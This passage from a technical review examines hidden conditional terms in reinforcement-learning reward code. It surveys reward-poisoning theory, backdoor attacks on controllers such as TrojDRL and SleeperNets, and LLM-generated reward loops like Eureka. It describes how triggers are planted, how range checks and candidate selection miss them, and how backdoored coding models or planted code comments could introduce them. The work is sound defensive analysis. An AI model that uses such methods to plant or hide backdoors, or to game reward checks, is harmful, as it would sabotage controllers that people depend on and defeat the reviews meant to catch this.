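*Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation* (Huang and Zhu, 2022) proves that when the cost parameters change slightly, K and k change at most in proportion. A linear controller can adjust its control by any amount, so a tiny change in the cost has only a small effect on it, whereas the tank's controller has to choose between two actions and can switch from one to the other. The constants in the bound grow when the controlled system settles slowly and when the cost function penalizes control effort only lightly,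 so the policy can change more in such systems.

There are also policies the adversary can't induce, however it changes the costs. A policy that makes the system unstable can't be optimal for any cost of the permitted type. Neither can some stabilizing policies, and Huang and Zhu give exact conditions for which ones can. In the finite table, by contrast, every policy is optimal for some reward. The restriction comes from the quadratic form of the cost, which can't express a condition such as "only when the flag is on", so the guarantee covers altered weights but not a conditional branch added to the code.

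In an experiment from the same work, a controller learned from 400 recorded steps was supposed to make a simulated vehicle settle at the origin of a three-dimensional space. An adversary could alter the recorded costs. Changing them by 2.296% in overall magnitude was enough to make the controller park the vehicle at (1, 0, −1), a point treated as dangerous in the experiment.

That percentage is an average over the recorded data, so it can be small even if the costs change a lot at a particular point. It therefore need not contradict the rule that small terms induce only behavior with a low true cost. Under the true costs, parking at the dangerous point costs 2 per step and parking at the origin costs nothing. Huang and Zhu print the altered cost parameters for a second learner, which updates while it interacts with the system. Under those parameters, the change is large where the vehicle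 ends up: parking at the dangerous point costs only about 0.58 per step, and moving back toward the origin also adds cost.

### A test for larger problems

Most tasks that engineers train on fit neither finite tables nor linear systems. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extended the theory to linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and next-state probabilities are linear functions of a list of features. A table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair.

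They call a task attackable if an adversary who tampers with rewards during training can make any no-regret learner follow a target policy in nearly all episodes while the total size of the changes, the adversary's budget, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. (A no-regret learner is one whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks toward zero.) To decide whether a task is attackable, they search for an alternative reward function that meets three conditions:

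- in every state that the target policy visits, the target action beats every other action by at least ε;
- the rewards for the target policy's own actions stay as they were;
- the reward parameters stay within a fixed size limit.

The search is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably. If the largest achievable ε is positive, the task is attackable. If it is zero or negative, the total change to the rewards that any successful attack needs grows in proportion to the length of training, even against a learner with no defenses. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such tasks intrinsically robust. Tasks can be robust because actions share features, so changing the reward for one action also changes it for others.

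The second condition keeps the adversary's budget low, because the adversary has nothing to alter once the learner behaves as intended. In the tank, the equivalent is a hidden penalty on draining when the flag is on, with the reward for holding left at 0.95. Holding forever is worth 9.5, so a penalty just above 0.3 makes holding the best plan. The trained controller then never drains in that state, so it never incurs the penalty. The rewards in its logs would match the specification at every step, so a comparison of coded and specified rewards has to include actions that the controller doesn't take.

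The test is exact, but it assumes episodes of fixed length and an adversary who knows the task. To apply it to standard deep-learning benchmarks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues first learned approximate linear features for each one. Poisoning was markedly harder in the cases that the test classed as robust, but they warn that this result gives no guarantee for the original, nonlinear task. The budget also matters less when the alteration is in the code, for the same reason as with stored data.

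### Learning from a reward that may be altered

A learner could also allow for its reward being wrong. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) assumed an adversary who changes the rewards just enough to put a target policy ahead of every alternative by a fixed margin. The learner sees only the altered rewards.

If an adversary stops as soon as the margin is reached, the alternatives it had to push down end up exactly at the margin. The learner can use these to work out which original rewards are possible, then choose the policy with the best worst-case return over all of them. Banihashem and colleagues proved that this policy's true return is at least as high as its return under the altered rewards. The true return of the adversary's policy can be arbitrarily low.

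In a toy chain of four states, the defended learner scored 0.03 under the true rewards, out of a possible 0.34. The defense recovers part of the loss, and it depends on guessing the adversary's margin. If the learner assumes a smaller margin than the adversary used, it learns exactly the adversary's policy. If it assumes too large a margin and nobody altered the rewards, it may give up the optimal policy. An adversary who knows about the defense can change the rewards more to create a larger margin.

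The method has further problems as a remedy for hidden terms. It needs a finite table of states, each of which every policy visits with some probability. The tank doesn't meet this condition because it never returns to a high level after draining. The method also assumes that the alteration is the smallest one that achieves its purpose. A forgotten debugging line has no purpose, so the set of original rewards that the learner reconstructs may not contain the right one. For accidental terms, checking the code against the specification seems more promising than relying on the learner to infer the original reward.

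### The best policy and the trained one

Nearly all of these results describe the best policy for a given reward, or a learner that trains long enough to find it, but real training stops earlier. If one episode in 1,000 starts in the tank's flag-on state, there is a 37% chance that a learner hasn't encountered that state after 1,000 episodes.

A learner that already drains gets only weak evidence from trying holding once. With the bonus of 0.05, holding once and then draining gives a return of 9.82, compared with 9.80 for draining immediately. If returns again have a standard deviation of 1, a learner that compares average returns needs about 20,000 tries of each action before this difference of 0.02 reaches two standard errors. If one episode in 1,000 starts in the relevant state, that takes 40 million episodes. A learner that already holds at every step compares 10.0 with 9.8, so it needs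 only a hundredth as many. The calculation is crude, because Q-learning reuses its estimates instead of comparing whole returns, and engineers often start extra episodes in rare states. But it shows how an added term can change the optimal policy while the trained controller still drains as if the term weren't there. Experiments in which controllers did learn a conditional behavior mostly use larger rewards or more frequent triggers.

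Approximation can also spread a term's effect beyond its trigger condition. In 2020, Huang and Zhu estimated the long-run costs of a random walk over 20 states using a formula with only three adjustable numbers. When they raised the cost in the last state from 1 to 20, the estimates for other states also moved far from the correct values. Part of that shift is legitimate, since a walk that starts nearby may reach the altered state, but a formula with three numbers can't fit a change in one state without shifting the rest. A neural network is far more flexible, but it also shares parameters between states. A hidden term could therefore cause slightly odd behavior when its trigger condition isn't met, or have no effect because the network treats both cases alike.

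An added term can also change the trained policy even when it provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). Both choose actions with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on differences between Q-values, as it does in the usual methods. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess that long training corrects, but a bad guess can slow learning severely.

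In the tank example, a term that provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged can still change the trained policy if training ends before the correction is complete. When the tank controller was trained in sweeps earlier, with every estimate starting at zero, draining overtook holding on the fifth sweep. Giving the flag-on state a potential of 1 delays this to the sixteenth sweep in that state and changes nothing when the flag is off. If training stops anywhere from the fifth sweep to the fifteenth, the controller drains with the flag off and holds with the flag on, as it does with the 0.05 bonus.

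## What experiments with conditional rewards have found

By the arithmetic above, a learner could easily miss a small bonus in a rare state. Nearly all experiments on whether learners pick up conditional rewards in practice come from security research. The researchers act as attackers who want a backdoored policy, and they usually change the rewards after the reward code has computed them. The learner receives only the resulting numbers, so the results are also relevant to terms inside the code.

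### A cart and two walking robots

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, ran the experiment whose setup is closest to a hidden reward term. They trained controllers for three simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. In Hopper and Walker2D, a one-legged robot and a two-legged robot, respectively, have to move forward. An attacker can read and edit the rewards in the stored past steps the controller learns from. The attacker doesn't change the recorded states or actions, and doesn't know the learning algorithm or the rules of the simulation.

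The trigger is a cart position more than 0.5 units to the right in CartPole, a head angle between 3 and 4 degrees in Hopper, and a backward lean of more than 34 degrees in Walker2D. Zhang and colleagues chose states that a normally trained controller rarely reaches, and in testing they set the position or angle to the trigger value themselves. The attacker wants the controller to take a fixed, harmful action whenever the condition holds. In CartPole this is a push to the right, and in Hopper and Walker2D it is a set of joint torques that makes the robot fall. An untrained robot falls constantly, so it probably passes through odd poses often in early training. That would give the learner much more practice with the trigger than the tank's flag does.

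The strength of the attack depends on a margin, the amount by which the attacker's preferred action must beat the alternatives in the attacker's own estimates. Zhang and colleagues tried six margins and repeated every experiment five times. The table gives the loss of return compared with a normally trained controller, first without the trigger (clean) and then with it.

| Margin | CartPole, clean | CartPole, triggered | Hopper, clean | Hopper, triggered | Walker2D, clean | Walker2D, triggered |
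|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 22.6% | 72.1% | 9.0% | 63.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 13.8% | 23.4% | 68.4% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 22.0% | 6.7% | 85.0% | 4.6% | 71.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 25.7% | 2.2% | 82.3% | 25.6% | 84.9% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 34.5% | 6.1% | 85.6% | 20.6% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 70.7% | 19.4% | 78.5% | 23.9% | 89.2% |

The abstract reports Hopper's results at a margin of 0.5 (a clean loss of 2.18% and a triggered loss of 82.31%) and Walker2D's at 0.25 (4.59% and 71.27%). At a margin of 0.5, Walker2D loses 25.57% of its clean return, more than the 23.91% maximum given in the text. An attacker would have to train and compare several controllers to pick the best margin for each robot, which someone tampering with a single training run can't do. Still, the abstract's claim isn't far off, because a margin of 0.25 works fairly well for both robots.

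The margin alone doesn't easily explain the clean losses for Hopper, which are above 20% at the two smallest margins, fall to 2.2% at 0.5 and rise again to 19.4% at 4. Zhang and colleagues attribute losses at large margins to unstable training, but that doesn't explain the losses at small ones. Some of the pattern may be ordinary variation between training runs, and the tables give averages without any measure of spread. A team would notice a clean loss of 20% only if it knew what an untampered controller would have scored.

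### Rules that would fit in reward code

In a second test on CartPole, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with three simpler ones. One subtracts a fixed penalty for every action except the attacker's preferred one while the trigger condition holds. Another gives the preferred action the highest possible reward and all other actions the lowest. The third adds a random amount to the reward for the preferred action and subtracts a random amount for the others. All three worked. Out of a possible 500, the controllers scored 7 to 16 with the trigger and 490 to 497 without it, compared with 8 and 497 for Zhang and colleagues' method.

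Of the methods in this experiment, the first two rules are the most like a line of reward code. They depend only on the current state and action and give the same amount every time, so a programmer could write either as an "if" statement like the one in the tank's code, and the controller would receive the same rewards. The elaborate method instead keeps updating a neural network during training to decide how much to change each reward.

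A fixed penalty can teach a controller to drop the pole, even though CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, because the cart can remain in the triggered region for many steps while the penalty accumulates. Suppose that balancing there takes a leftward push on every other step. If the penalty for each of those pushes is above 2, the average reward per step is negative, and letting the pole fall quickly gives a higher total reward unless the cart can leave the region with little penalty.

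The elaborate method makes smaller changes to the rewards. On Zhang and colleagues' measure of total alteration, it scored 1.64 in triggered states, against 4.00 for the fixed penalty and 5.00 for the highest-and-lowest rule. Over all states it scored only slightly lower than the others, at 1.58 against 1.75 and 1.99, because it also makes small changes in many ordinary states. A check for unusually large rewards would be less likely to catch it, but a reviewer comparing rewards with the specification could find differences in many more states.

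The two sets of CartPole results don't agree. In the first table, the controller's triggered score never fell below 136, compared with 8 in the second test. *UNIDOOR* (2025), a study of similar attacks, found that pushing constantly in one direction ends a CartPole run after about 10 steps. Scores of 7 to 16 therefore fit a controller that nearly always pushes right under the trigger. An average of 136 could come from a mixture of runs that learned the push and runs that didn't, or from five runs that all half learned it.

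In *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber–Physical Systems*, Jiang, Liu and Kong also used ordinary system states as triggers. Their reward is a formula derived from a formal specification of the goal and safety limits, so nobody chooses weights by hand. The attacker can change sensor data and rewards during training but doesn't know the learning algorithm. Jiang and colleagues report that, on four simulated robot tasks, the resulting controllers broke the safety limits when the trigger occurred and otherwise worked normally. Deriving a reward from a specification therefore doesn't protect against backdoors if someone can alter the reward values afterward.

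### Why one fixed amount doesn't always work

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) began this line of work with six Atari games. The trigger is a three-by-three-pixel patch in a corner of the screen. When it appears, the reward is changed to +1 if the controller takes the attacker's chosen action and −1 if it doesn't. In the weaker of the paper's two threat models, the attacker controls only the observations and rewards. The paper describes this as the risk of training in an environment that someone else has built or tampered with, which would include reward code from a third party.

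Kiourti and colleagues found that altering 20,000 of 80 million training states was enough to make controllers take a chosen action 99% to 100% of the time when a patch was on screen. In Breakout, a controller trained under the weaker threat model lost a life after 26 steps on average when it saw the patch, compared with 723 steps for a normal controller. Without the patch, the attacked controller lasted 621 steps and the normal one 613. The researchers didn't test controllers with continuous outputs, such as motor torques, but expected the attack to work on those too.

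Rathbun and colleagues tested the same fixed rule in *SleeperNets*, and its results varied widely by task. It reached 99.8% success in Breakout but only 57.2% in a simulated highway merge. In a car-racing game it reached 73.0%, but the controller's clean return fell to about a quarter of normal, which any team would have noticed. Each figure comes from the better of two reward sizes for that task, averaged over three runs.

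In the tank example, a fixed rule can fail because its rewards are too small. Suppose again that the controller can end the run by shutting the plant down, and that an added rule replaces the reward in the flag-on state with +c for shutting down and −c for anything else. Shutting down is worth c. With a discount of 0.9, draining is worth −c + 0.9 × 10 = 9 − c, so the rule works only if c is above 4.5. With a discount of 0.99, normal level is worth 100, and c has to be above 49.5. A rule that gives +1 and −1 does not change the best policy in either case, however often the learner meets the trigger.

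Rathbun and colleagues proved with a small example that raising c doesn't always help either. One action earns the bonus only once. The other gives a reward of −c at first but leads to a state where the trigger remains and the controller can collect the bonus at every later step. At a discount of 0.9, the first action is worth c and the second is worth −c + 9c = 8c, so the second is better for any positive c.

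In a second example, which concerns clean performance, a controller can take a short or a long route to a goal, and the trigger appears at random along the way. The longer route gives it more chances to collect the bonus and so earns more reward, even though the task calls for the shorter one. A fixed bonus can therefore make a controller seek out the trigger condition, and testers could look for this behavior. The tank's controller can't do this because it can't affect the maintenance flag.

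The adaptive version in *SleeperNets* avoids both problems. After each episode, the attacker estimates how much return followed each altered step and sizes the changes so that later consequences cancel. Success rose to 100% on all six tasks, with clean returns of at least 96.5% of normal. Ordinary reward code can't do the same, because it scores each step before the later rewards are known, but the person who writes it can choose a separate amount for each condition. The 0.05 in the tank's code works because it is larger than the action gap in that one state. The failures above come from using a single amount everywhere, so they are weak evidence about a term fitted to one condition.

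### Rewards within the normal range

Large changes to rewards are easy to detect. In the Atari game Q*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, the altered rewards from both *TrojDRL* and *SleeperNets* ranged from −5 to 6. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, point out that flagging any reward outside the normal range catches these changes with no false alarms. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes much of the effect of large changes.

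The two older attacks did much worse when they had to keep rewards within the range seen so far. *SleeperNets* still reached 100% in Breakout but fell to 55.6% in Q*bert, 1.5% in the highway merge and 0.06% in a network-defense simulation. The shutdown example shows why, since shutting down is worth at most 1 and draining is worth at least 9 if every reward must be between 0 and 1.

The new attack keeps rewards in range and also rewrites the recorded actions, so the learner credits the attacker's chosen action with results that a different action produced. It succeeded 100% of the time on five of seven tasks, 93.2% in network defense and 61.6% in the highway merge. Reward code can't rewrite recorded actions, so the test in which Rathbun and colleagues left that step out is more relevant here. In that test, success in network defense fell below 5%.

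The results differ between tasks depending on how much harm the chosen action does. In Breakout, a player can often stand still for several steps without harm, and even the weaker attacks worked there. In Frogger, one move down at the wrong moment can end the game, and with 0.3% of steps altered the weaker attacks stayed below 5%. This agrees with the earlier bound on the damage a small term can do.

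A range check can miss hidden terms. In the tank's altered code, holding with the flag on earns 1.00, the same as a step at normal level, so the check would pass it. Removing a penalty also keeps the reward in range. The triggers in these experiments appear on scattered steps, so a bonus has little time to build up, whereas the tank's flag stays on and gives it more time.

### Conditional rewards that no one wrote

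A conditional reward can come from the environment even when the reward code is correct and the logs are untouched. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) studies the common practice of training against a pre-trained opponent downloaded from the internet. The malicious opponent can influence training only by playing the game. It sometimes makes a particular series of moves, and if the learner responds in the way the attacker wants, the opponent plays badly for a while, so the learner wins points that the reward code correctly awards.

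During training, the opponent gave its signal, four steps without moving, with a probability of 3%. In three two-player Atari games, the trained controllers then responded as the attacker intended to between 31.4% and 91.3% of signals. Networks with a memory of earlier steps were more susceptible, which makes sense because the reward for responding comes later. The reported drop of over 80% in return comes from Boxing, where one such controller's return fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when signals took up 30% of the test steps. At 10%, it fell only to 67.9. In one test, 128,000 further steps of training against normal opponents lowered the response rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

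Liu and colleagues say that a defender would struggle to tell training with the malicious opponent from normal training. That seems too strong for at least one of their cases, Pong, where a controller without memory scored 15.3 against a clean opponent after the attack, compared with 18.9 without the attack.

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), the attacker plants conditional behavior by supplying the simulator, without seeing or changing the rewards. The attack matched or beat older attacks that change rewards, and the behavior carried over from simulation to a real robot. Even a perfect check of the reward code therefore covers only part of what the controller learns from.

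The next table summarizes the four main studies after Zhang and colleagues' study. Success is the share of triggered cases in which the controller did what the attacker wanted.

| Study | Tasks | What the attacker can change | Success | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiourti and colleagues | Six Atari games | Observations and rewards; also actions in the stronger version | 99–100% | In Breakout, 621 steps per life against 613 normally |
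| *SleeperNets* | Two Atari games, car racing, highway merge, robot car, Bitcoin trading | Observations and rewards, after each episode | 100% on all six | At least 96.5% of normal return |
| *Adversarial Inception* | Four Atari games, network defense, highway merge, robot car | Recorded observations, actions and rewards, with rewards kept in range | 61.6–100% | Higher than under either older attack on five of seven tasks |
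| Liu and colleagues | Three two-player Atari games | Only the opponent's own moves | 31.4–91.3% | In Pong without memory, 15.3 against 18.9 normally |

### From games to plants

Most of these controllers play video games or move simulated robots, and the behavior they learn under the trigger is crude. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that teaching a controller to fail at balancing is relatively easy, and that redirecting it to a different task would be harder. They also concede that access to the training data isn't always realistic. Rathbun and colleagues go further in *Adversarial Inception* and assume that the attacker can't change the simulator's source code, which is where a hidden term would be.

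The theory also suggests that a small term would cause mild failures rather than crude ones. An experiment that counts falls or lost lives wouldn't detect a change as mild as the tank controller's failure to drain during maintenance. None of these studies tests a term as close to the action gap as the tank's 0.05 bonus, which learners could plausibly miss.

A few tests took place outside simulation. Besides the robot test in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes an attack on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, that uses printed patterns as triggers. Someone has to place such a pattern in the robot's view, so it is less like a condition such as the maintenance flag than Zhang and colleagues' head angles are.

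There is less evidence from infrastructure, and no published experiment appears to have trained a grid, building or process controller on a conditional reward. The closest is probably *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023), in which a special driving behavior triggers the backdoor in a learned traffic-light controller. The vehicles produce the trigger, so nobody has to interfere with the controller's sensors.

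Research on energy systems has mostly studied other attacks. *Adversarial poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning-driven energy pricing* studied an agent that sets prices for small local grids. Altered data from a small fraction of the grid controllers slowed the agent's learning, and larger changes made it run at a loss, but the damage was general and had no trigger. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tested false readings sent to a trained controller that manages electricity demand. The strongest attack more than tripled power consumption, but the distortions in the readings were obvious. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) found that even random attacks on trained grid controllers could cut performance by more than 70%. Controllers this fragile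 could fail in unusual conditions without any hidden term, so a failure in a rare state isn't by itself evidence that the reward code contains one.

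## Reward code written by language models

When a language model writes reward code, it can add a conditional term that nobody chose, whereas an attacker chose the altered rewards in the experiments above. Most systems of this kind generate many candidate functions, train a policy on each and keep the best performer. This selection works well against mistakes that affect ordinary operation, but it gives almost no protection against terms that apply only in rare states.

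### The Eureka loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, built the system that most later ones follow. Eureka starts with two pieces of text: a short description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, without any existing reward code. The source code tells the language model which variables exist and what they mean. The loop then has five steps:

1. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, writes 16 reward functions independently of each other. Each function has to report its terms separately as well as their total.
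2. Proximal policy optimization trains a separate policy on every function that runs.
3. A task score rates each policy. People wrote this score beforehand, and it is separate from the generated rewards. For the tasks with two robot hands, it is simply whether the policy succeeded.
4. The function whose policy scores highest wins the round.
5. The winning code goes back to GPT-4 with its score and a record of how each term's value changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions, which may adjust a weight, change a formula or add a term.

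Ma, Liang and colleagues ran five rounds and restarted the loop five times for each task, so one task could use 400 candidate functions. The loop records each term because a score alone doesn't show why a reward failed. A term that stays flat throughout training, for example, probably isn't helping the controller learn.

The Eureka paper compares Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks, using 29 simulated tasks and 10 kinds of robot. It reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed the expert ones on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on all nine tasks in one set and on 15 of 20 in the other. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the reported figure appears to count ties as wins. The training settings had been tuned for the expert rewards, which if anything favored the experts.

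### Later systems and uses in control

Much of the later work changes what the loop stores from one round to the next. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of named reward modules, each with a written description, and builds every candidate as a weighted sum of modules from the pool. After each round it merges the modules of the better candidates, but it returns to the previous pool if no candidate comes close to the best score so far. On 17 tasks, with about as many training runs as Eureka, it beat the best earlier system by an average of 25.2% in one group of tasks and 6.6% in the other. In the second group it came first on only two of ten tasks, so its average lead there comes from a few large wins.

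*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) stores every reward program in a tree, along with the policy it produced and notes on how that policy moved. A second model writes the notes from videos of the robot. The paper gives the example of a four-legged robot that is told to trot but pulls itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag, and still earns a high reward for moving forward. For a canter, a gait with a particular order of footfalls, ROOT's policy matched the pattern 70.5% of the time and Eureka's 0.8%. Other systems matched or beat ROOT on some gaits, such as a sideways crawl, where one scored 65.2% against ROOT's 47.7%.

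Two other projects reorganize how language models write reward code. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short stages with a simpler reward for each. *R^2E* (2026) assigns specialized roles to different parts of the process and moves from broad exploration to refining what works.

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) also automate the task score, using language models to derive it from a written description of the system and the goal. They report results comparable to or better than Eureka's, but they found that the average candidate fails, so the method depends on running the process several times and picking the best result.

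Control engineers also use language models to design rewards. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) describes generating rewards for a controller that routes traffic between satellites, with simulated network performance as the score. Cai, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks*, list reward design as one of four roles for language models in managing wireless networks. For manufacturing, *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) reviews LAMARL, a system in which a model writes the reward function before training starts. Physical robots trained this way assembled themselves into shapes. The review notes that this is unusual because most such work stays in simulation. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026),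 in *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques*, list seven systems in which models write rewards or training tasks, only two of which were tested on real robots.

### The selection blind spot

The task score is an average over the episodes the team uses for scoring. Suppose a team runs a loop like Eureka's on the water tank and scores every candidate by its average intended return over the same 100 test episodes. Candidate A is the specified reward code, and candidate B adds the 0.05 bonus for holding when the maintenance flag is on. If training finds the best policy for each, the two policies differ only when the water level is high and the flag is on, and one episode in 1,000 starts in that state.

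The chance that none of the 100 test episodes starts there is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, and then A and B get the same score and the choice between them is arbitrary. If one test episode does start there, B's return in that episode is 9.5 instead of 9.8, which lowers its average by 0.003, or 0.03%. Real scores vary by much more. In *MLREF*, training with one reward function for a simulated four-legged robot from five random seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of 2.4%. Any candidate that happened to train slightly better would beat A, with or without a hidden term.

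Generating more candidates doesn't help avoid hidden terms either. Ma, Liang and colleagues point out that the chance of every function in a batch being faulty falls exponentially with the size of the batch, and in their tests at least one of the first 16 always ran. Larger batches help with crashes because the loop can detect which functions crash. Suppose that each new function has a 10% chance of containing a term for some rare state, and that the term doesn't affect the score. The chance that all 16 functions contain one is negligible, but the highest-scoring function still has a 10% chance of containing one, the same as a function picked at random.

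Later rounds can make this worse, because each one starts from the previous winner's code. Suppose, for illustration, that every rewrite has a 10% chance of adding such a term and none removes one. The chance that the fifth winner contains at least one is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. In practice, a rewrite may well delete a term. For example, GPT-4 might remove the tank's bonus because its record is flat. But the loop does remove harmful terms that apply often, so any harmful terms left in the final code will tend to be ones that rarely apply.

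Hidden terms are hard to detect from the record of individual terms. If candidate B reports its bonus as a separate term, that term averages only 0.00005 per step, compared with 1.00 for staying in service, even if the controller holds at every step of the one episode in 1,000. A summary with two decimal places would show it as 0.00. If the code waives the over-limit penalty instead, there is no extra term to report.

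Scoring by video, as ROOT does, catches bad behavior that a numerical score misses, but the videos also come from ordinary episodes. Having a language model write the score doesn't obviously help, because if the description of the tank doesn't mention maintenance, the score probably won't either. The team could report scores separately for each kind of starting state, which would show the difference between 9.5 and 9.8, but someone has to include the flag-on state.

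Choosing the highest-scoring function can also go wrong for ordinary reasons. When Liu, Wang and colleagues switched off parts of their system, it often chose functions that scored well during the search but did worse in the final test.

### Errors that models make unprompted

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how reward design by language models fails when nobody is interfering. Its main tests use MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In one of these, DoorKey-8×8, the controller has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the environment gives a reward only at the goal. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote reward functions that added bonuses along the way.

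With no added bonuses, controllers succeeded in 2.3% of episodes at the end of training. With a single generated reward function, the average was 58.3% and the standard deviation was 47 points. When Wang and colleagues trained controllers with each of five generated functions from each of five random seeds, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance in success, with an interval from 66% to 100%. In a different grid world, where the controller has to avoid lava, the generated rewards lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%.

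The audit of the generated code found two recurring faults. One is reward flooding, in which a small bonus at every step adds up to more than the reward for completing the task. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the controller walked in circles collecting it and succeeded about 5% of the time. Fifty such steps earn 1 before discounting, about as much as the environment gives for reaching the goal. The bicycle reward had the same fault 28 years earlier. The other recurring fault is using the interface incorrectly, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions or reading a variable that doesn't exist. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to have any effect.

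Reward flooding doesn't fit the definition of a hidden term, because the bonus applied throughout normal operation. However, a misread interface could easily produce a hidden term. For example, a model might read the tank simulator's source code, find an uncommented variable called `flag`, and treat it as a sign that someone is calibrating the level gauge. Waiving the over-limit penalty while the flag is on would then be sensible, and the code would return the altered rewards.

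Wang and colleagues tried to repair bad reward functions automatically. They used simple rules to check the results of a 500-episode trial run. One rule flagged possible reward hacking if the average reward was above 0.5 and success was below 20%, and another flagged weak bonuses if both figures were below 0.1. The language model then received its old code, the results and any warnings, and tried again, up to three times. Success in DoorKey rose to 97.6%, close to the 100% achieved with a hand-written reward. The tank's 0.05 bonus would trigger neither rule, because a controller trained with it still succeeds in 999 of 1,000 episodes.

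Much of the repair loop's improvement also appeared in the controls. Giving the model only the numbers and asking it to improve reached 68.6%. Adding a fixed list of common failures, without any diagnosis of the particular run, reached 87.6%, which is not clearly different from the repair loop's 97.6% with ten seeds. The strictest control gave the model full documentation and the list of common failures before its first attempt, so that only the feedback from the trial runs differed. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes for three models on DoorKey and on KeyCorridor, a harder task.

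| Model | Task | First attempt | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey | 79.2 | 94.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey | 91.1 | 99.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A simpler method did about as well with the same budget. Haiku wrote two candidates, then revised the better one twice without any diagnosis. This method reached 98.4% on DoorKey, compared with 94.6% for the repair loop.

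Good documentation seems to be the easiest way to prevent interface errors. With the full prompt, none of the first or final functions read an undocumented variable or used an invalid action number. This check only tests whether the code used the interface in a permitted way. Code from a model that misunderstood the tank's flag would still pass, because the flag is a documented variable.

Automatic warnings can also make good code worse. On two simulated running tasks, which have no definition of success, the rules counted success as zero and warned of reward hacking in every round, so the model deleted terms that had been helping.

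### Where an outsider's influence could enter

Someone who can't edit the reward code might still influence the model that writes it. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a 2026 survey, sorts backdoors in robots run by language models into those that enter through the prompt, third-party components, or training. Reward-writing systems have similar entry points in the prompt text, the model's weights, and the stored code that the loop reuses.

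Eureka's prompt includes the environment's source code, apart from any reward code, and source code usually contains comments. Teams often get such code from someone else. According to *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025), practitioners commonly take code and trained models from public repositories and change them as little as possible, because small changes can hurt performance. A comment doesn't affect how the simulator runs, so the simulator's tests don't check it, but the language model still reads it. Documentation and task descriptions reach the language model in the same way.

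Small differences in the prompt can matter even without malicious intent. When Wang and colleagues removed a field containing plain-language descriptions of events from both the prompt and the reward function's inputs, success on KeyCorridor rose from 55.2% to 86.8%. The two conditions used separately generated functions and only five seeds each, so part of the gap may be due to chance. The prompt's influence also undermines the argument for generating many candidates, because all 16 come from the same prompt.

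The nearest evidence comes from models that write control programs for robots. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who controls the example programs in the prompt and some of the functions that the generated code calls. On a system whose generated code builds maps of where a robot arm should and shouldn't go, the attack succeeded in 83.3% of cases and lowered normal task accuracy only from 66.7% to 63.3%. The target was GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, so the success rate may not carry over to them.

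A model's weights are harder to check than a prompt. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who fine-tunes a coding model and publishes the weights for others to download. Their backdoored models carried out the attacker's chosen action in up to 96.2% of triggered cases and kept their normal coding performance. The attack took more effort than earlier ones on chat models, and it made the models run commands rather than write subtly wrong code. The result still shows that good benchmark scores are no evidence that a downloaded model has no backdoor.

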